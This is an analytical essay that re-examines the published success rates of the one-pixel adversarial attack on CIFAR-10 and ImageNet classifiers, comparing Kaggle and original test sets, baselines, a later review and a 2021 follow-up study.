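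A program that tries every candidate has the same final success rate whatever the order, so that rate cannot show whether an OPPSLA program's rules suit the new classifier. An experimenter has to compare the program's query count with the counts for a random order and for a program that OPPSLA writes specifically for that classifier. If the reused program needs no fewer queries than the random order, its rules have not transferred, even if it fools the new classifier on many images.

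## The published one-pixel success rates, re-examined

The best-known one-pixel success rate, about 68%, comes from the abstract of Su and colleagues' paper and is an average over three networks on Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10. On the original test set, the average was 29.7%. Anyone comparing a new attack with theirs needs to know which figure to use and why the two differ so much.

### Where the 68% comes from

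The abstract has changed over time. The first preprint gave 73.8%, later versions 70.97% and then 68.36%, and the most recent text 67.97%. The last two figures are plain averages of the rates for AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16, in that order:

(68.71 + 72.85 + 63.53) / 3 = 68.36

(68.71 + 71.66 + 63.53) / 3 = 67.97

Only the rate for Network in Network differs. The revision was incomplete, since the abstract gives 67.97% and the results table in the same version gives 72.85%. That version also discusses a confidence of 5.53% on ImageNet, while its table gives 22.91%. The calculations below use 72.85%, and using 67.97% instead would change them little.

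The 68% success rate is an average across networks, and no single network had that rate. The share of images that fooled at least one network could be higher. The abstract mentions the original test set but omits the success rates on it, which were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for the three networks.

The Kaggle rates also do not seem to match the stated sample size. Su and colleagues describe attacking 500 random images per network, so every untargeted success rate should be a multiple of 0.2%. The three rates on the original test set are, corresponding to 113, 176 and 157 successes, but none of the Kaggle rates is. For AllConv, the reported 68.71% falls between the rates for 343 successes (68.6%) and 344 (68.8%). The ImageNet rate of 16.04% has the same problem, since 24 successes in 150 images give 16.00% and 25 give 16.67%.

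The paper gives a total of 36,000 adversarial images, but the five CIFAR-10 experiments it describes, each with 500 images and nine targets, would make 22,500 attacks. The number of images behind the 68% success rate is therefore uncertain.

### What changed between the two test sets

From the Kaggle images to the original test set, the success rate fell by 46 percentage points on AllConv, 38 on Network in Network and 32 on VGG16. At least five conditions changed:

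| Condition | Kaggle images | Original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Some rotated, clipped, blurred or with bad pixels | The standard test images |
| Images the network already mislabelled | Included | Excluded |
| Untargeted score | Any of nine targets | Any of nine targets, and a true untargeted attack |
| Population and generations | 400 × 100 | 300 × 50 for targeted attacks, 400 × 100 for untargeted ones |
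| Networks | First versions | Network in Network without its second average pooling layer, AllConv without batch normalisation on its first layer |

The scoring rule had little effect, since "any of nine" and the true untargeted attack gave similar rates on the original test set.

The same comparison suggests that the search budget had little effect on the success rate. The true untargeted attack could make 40,400 queries per image and the nine shortened targeted searches could make 137,700 in total, yet their success rates were similar. On the Kaggle images, nine full searches could make 363,600 queries per image. The extra queries may have led to a few more successes, but they are unlikely to have doubled the rate.

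Images that the networks had already mislabelled could explain only part of the gap. Su and colleagues' description suggests that they treated the network's own label for each Kaggle image as the true one, so any change of label counted as a success. Their ImageNet result fits this reading. They attacked AlexNet, which mislabels 42.74% of test images without an attack, so their 16.04% success rate cannot have counted those mistakes as successes.

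Suppose instead that every mislabelled Kaggle image counted as a success. Removing those images gives the lowest possible success rate on the correctly labelled ones:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Kaggle rate | Lowest possible rate on correct images | Original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 86.94% | 68.71% | 64.0% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 87.70% | 72.85% | 69.0% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 85.45% | 63.53% | 57.3% | 31.40% |

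For AllConv, the calculation is (68.71 − 13.06) / 86.94 = 64.0%. The average falls from 68.4% to 63.5%, which is still more than twice the average on the original test set. This assumes the networks were as accurate on the attacked images as the paper's accuracy figures imply. They could have been less accurate on the altered images, but existing mistakes would explain the whole gap only if the networks mislabeled about 55% of those images before the attack.

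The changes to the networks can't explain all of the drop either. Su and colleagues list no change to VGG16, but the success rate against it halved.

The images are therefore the most likely main cause. On the Kaggle images, even random search succeeded on 49.70% of images against AllConv, more than twice the rate of differential evolution on the original test set. Excluding images that AllConv already misclassified, in the same way as before, random search would still have succeeded on at least 42.1%. AllConv also changed between the experiments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

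Su and colleagues suggest that the original images contain less noise, so the networks label them more accurately and with more confidence. This is plausible, but their table for the original test set does not list the networks' clean accuracies. A direct test would be to run the same untargeted attack with the same trained network on both sets, using only correctly labelled images.

The targeted rates fell even more sharply:

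| Network | Targeted rate, Kaggle | Targeted rate, original | Wrong labels per fooled image, Kaggle | Wrong labels per fooled image, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 19.82% | 3.56% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Network in Network | 23.15% | 4.93% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| VGG16 | 17.09% | 6.00% | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The last two columns multiply the targeted rate by nine and divide it by the "any of nine" rate. On the original test set, the attack fooled fewer images and reached fewer wrong labels on each image it fooled. The effects of the images and the search budget are harder to separate here because there is no full-length targeted run on the original test set. The shorter search may have found one wrong label for an image and missed others.

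### Which networks were easier to fool?

On the Kaggle images, VGG16 was the hardest of the three networks to fool. On the original test set, AllConv was. With 500 images per network, some of these differences are clear and others are not:

| Comparison | Kaggle difference | p | Original difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network − AllConv | 4.1 points | 0.15 | 12.6 points | 0.00001 |
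| Network in Network − VGG16 | 9.3 points | 0.002 | 3.8 points | 0.20 |
| VGG16 − AllConv | −5.2 points | 0.08 | 8.8 points | 0.002 |

These p-values assume that the samples are independent and that the stated count of 500 Kaggle images is correct. On the Kaggle images, only the difference between Network in Network and VGG16 is clear. On the original test set, AllConv was clearly harder to fool than the other two networks, but it is unclear which of those two was easier to fool.

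The reversal between VGG16 and AllConv is probably not due to chance. VGG16's rate went from 5.2 points below AllConv's to 8.8 points above it, a swing of 14 points with a standard error of about four. Su and colleagues attribute the changed order to the networks' different behaviour on images they classify with low and high confidence. The change to AllConv's first layer could also have reversed the order, even with the same images, if it made AllConv harder to fool.

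The mix of classes could also affect these differences. Su and colleagues found that the attack could turn cats into dogs much more easily than into automobiles. On the original test set, it often turned ships into airplanes but rarely did the reverse. A sample with more ships could therefore have a higher success rate. Using the same images for all three networks would remove this source of variation.

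### The random-search baseline

On the Kaggle images, differential evolution had a higher success rate than random search on every network:

| Network | Differential evolution | Random search | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 19.01 points | 1.4 |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 31.13 points | 1.7 |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 47.96 points | 4.1 |

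The paper describes differential evolution as 19.01%, 31.13% and 47.96% "more efficient", but these figures are percentage-point differences in success rate. Measuring efficiency would also require the number of queries, which the paper does not make clear.

The one-pixel paper gives two budgets for random search, 100 and 80,000 attempts per image. The actual budget may have been 100, because the paper's rule for recording confidence also refers to 100 attempts.

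The figure of 80,000 doesn't fit differential evolution either. The success rates and confidences for differential evolution in this comparison are identical to those in the main Kaggle results, so they appear to come from the same nine targeted searches, which could make up to 363,600 queries per image in total. That is 4.5 times random search's budget if it had 80,000 attempts, and more than 3,600 times if it had 100. The baseline therefore doesn't show how much of differential evolution's lead comes from the evolutionary search rather than from the larger budget.

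The number of attempts also affects what the baseline implies about the networks. Since random search succeeded on almost half the images against AllConv, Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common. That follows if random search made only 100 attempts per image, but with 80,000 attempts it could have succeeded even where few pixel changes fool the network.

For VGG16, it matters just as much whether images the network already mislabels count as successes. Random search succeeded on 15.57% of the images, and VGG16 mislabels 14.55% without any attack. If the 15.57% includes those mistakes, random search fooled VGG16 on only about 1.2% of the images the network had labelled correctly.

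Random search had a higher average confidence than differential evolution on AllConv (87.73% compared with 79.40%), but this does not mean it found better changes. Each average covers only successful attacks, and random search probably succeeded on the easiest images. Its average also uses the highest confidence from all its attempts on each image.

### Three and five pixels

The paper reports higher Kaggle success rates for attacks on three and five pixels:

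| Pixels changed | Average over nine targets | Any of nine targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1, AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% |
| 3 | 40.57% | 86.53% |
| 5 | 44.00% | 86.34% |

According to the table's caption, the three-pixel attack ran on AllConv and the five-pixel attack on Network in Network, but the method section describes both as experiments on AllConv. The discussion of confidence supports the method section, because it presents the values for one, three and five pixels as a series that starts with AllConv's one-pixel value.

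If both attacks ran on AllConv, raising the limit from three pixels to five did not raise the untargeted success rate, which fell by 0.19 points, or about one image in 500. The five-pixel attack reached more wrong labels per image, averaging 3.96 compared with 3.65. The images it failed to fool may have been difficult even with five pixels, or the search may have missed changes that would have worked.

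If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel success rates come from different networks, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of two extra pixels. Each rate could then be safely compared only with the one-pixel rate on the same network. The gain over one pixel would be 17.8 points for three pixels on AllConv and 13.5 points for five pixels on Network in Network.

### One pixel beside 33 and 1,024

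Another table compares the one-pixel attack on the original test set with two earlier attacks. LSA is a black-box attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a white-box attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that changes every pixel.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Network in Network | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 1 | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| LSA | 33 and 30 | 97.89% | 97.98% |
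| FGSM | 1,024 | 93.67% | 90.93% |

These rates do not support the caption's conclusion that one pixel is enough to create adversarial images from most natural images. Both are well below half, and the upper end of the 95% interval for Network in Network is only 39.5%. The table also leaves out AllConv, where the rate was 22.60%. The conclusion would fit the Kaggle rates better.

The table gives no limit on how far each attack may change a colour value. In the one-pixel attacks on the Kaggle images, the changed pixel's three colour values moved by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255, depending on the network. FGSM spreads its changes over the whole image and normally has a much tighter limit on each value. Its success rate depends on that limit, so "1,024 pixels" does not describe its threat model.

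LSA is closer to the one-pixel attack because it also changes a limited number of pixels, but the two attacks differ in both pixel limit and search method. Ranking the search methods would require LSA's success rate with one pixel, or differential evolution's with about 30, on the same trained networks and images. The table shows that an attack changing about 30 pixels could cause nearly every image in its own test to be misclassified.

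### Changes to the published method

The later text by Su and colleagues changes the description of the attack as well as the headline rate. Its formula for differential evolution has a minus sign where the earlier version had a plus sign, which confirms that the plus sign was a misprint.

The later text also gives a higher stopping threshold for the targeted Kaggle attacks. The search ends when the probability of the target class exceeds 90%, up from 50% in the earlier version. Even more of the average 20,000 evaluations per adversarial image on VGG16 may therefore have come after the attack had succeeded.

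That would fit the claim that attacks on the Kaggle images always succeeded early, and would make the shortened targeted search on the original test set less concerning. Someone reproducing the attack should test both thresholds and record the first query that produces a wrong label.

### How a 2026 review presents the rates

Later papers that cite the result tend to omit that it is an average and that the images came from Kaggle. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, for example, states that early success rates reached up to 68% on CIFAR-10 but dropped to around 16% on ImageNet. "Up to" is wrong because the 68% was an average, and the review does not mention Kaggle.

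"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" attributes its lower success rate on ImageNet (16.04%, compared with 68% on CIFAR-10) to larger images and richer features. But the ImageNet experiment also used a different network, and the same query budget had to cover a search space about 50 times larger. It also used a true untargeted attack, whereas the 68% comes from nine targeted attacks per image. The 16.04% is better compared with the rates of 22.60% to 35.20% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, although the networks still differ.

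The review's table of attack methods combines results from even more varied conditions:

| Method | Success rate in the review | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 42–71% | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that adapts how it samples | 26–50% | Traffic signs and handwritten digits |
| Smell Bees Optimization, a search modelled on foraging bees | 24–82.8% | Handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 |
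| Particle swarm optimisation | 26–77% | Facial expressions |
| CriPI, an iterative search for critical pixels | 61–86% | CIFAR-10 |

The same table gives CriPI's success rate with five pixels as 83%, so the upper ends of these ranges don't establish that it is the strongest attack. The range for differential evolution is also too narrow, because Su and colleagues' ImageNet rate and all three of their rates on the original CIFAR-10 test set are below 42%.

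A second table in the review includes other kinds of result in its column for attack success rates. One entry, 49.41%, is labelled "detection", and another is the number of bits a method can hide in an image. One row gives a range of 63–71% on CIFAR-10, which matches the lowest and highest Kaggle rates in the later text of the one-pixel paper. The same row gives the dataset size as 60,000, the size of all of CIFAR-10, although Su and colleagues describe attacking 500 images per network.

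The review's citations make these figures hard to trace. It credits the original one-pixel attack to reference 3 in one place and reference 77 in another, but its tables list reference 3 as a study of receptive fields and reference 77 as a study of data hiding.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* warns readers not to compare the success rates directly, because the studies used different data, networks, attack goals and settings. It adds that a rigorous ranking would need standardised tests, which the field lacks. Rerunning the published attacks could provide them, but only two of the 32 studies came with complete code repositories.

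### Could 43.40% on VGG-16 be ranked?

In their 2021 study of pixel space, Wang and colleagues reported a one-pixel success rate of 43.40% on VGG-16. This is 12 points above Su and colleagues' rate on the original test set and 20 points below their Kaggle rate. The other two networks show why it would be wrong to conclude that Wang and colleagues had a stronger attack:

| Network | Su and colleagues, Kaggle | Su and colleagues, original | Wang and colleagues, original |
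|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 22.60% | 12.80% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 21.00% |
| VGG-16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 43.40% |

On the original images, Wang and colleagues reported the lower success rate on two networks and the higher one on VGG-16. If one search had simply been stronger, it would have had the higher rate on all three. Differences between the trained networks probably explain part of the pattern, and one search may also have suited VGG-16 better.

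The two groups may also have used different denominators. Su and colleagues attacked only correctly labelled images from the original test set. Wang and colleagues did not count images the model already mislabelled as successes, but they may have kept those images in the denominator. Their 43.40% corresponds to 217 successes on 500 images. If their VGG-16 had labelled 425 of the 500 correctly, for example, the success rate on correctly labelled images would be 51.1%.

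Running both programs on both trained VGG-16 networks would separate the effect of the attack from that of the network. All four runs would need the same input resolution and the same images, limited to those that both networks label correctly. Each program could change all three colour values of one pixel and would have the same total query budget, including restarts. Both would run a true untargeted attack and count any wrong label as a success.

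If one program had a clearly higher success rate on both networks, it would be the stronger attack on VGG-16 under those conditions. If each program did better on a different network, there would be no single ranking. If the two programs had similar success rates on each network, but both had much higher rates on one of them, the gap between 31.40% and 43.40% would mainly reflect how the two groups trained their classifiers.
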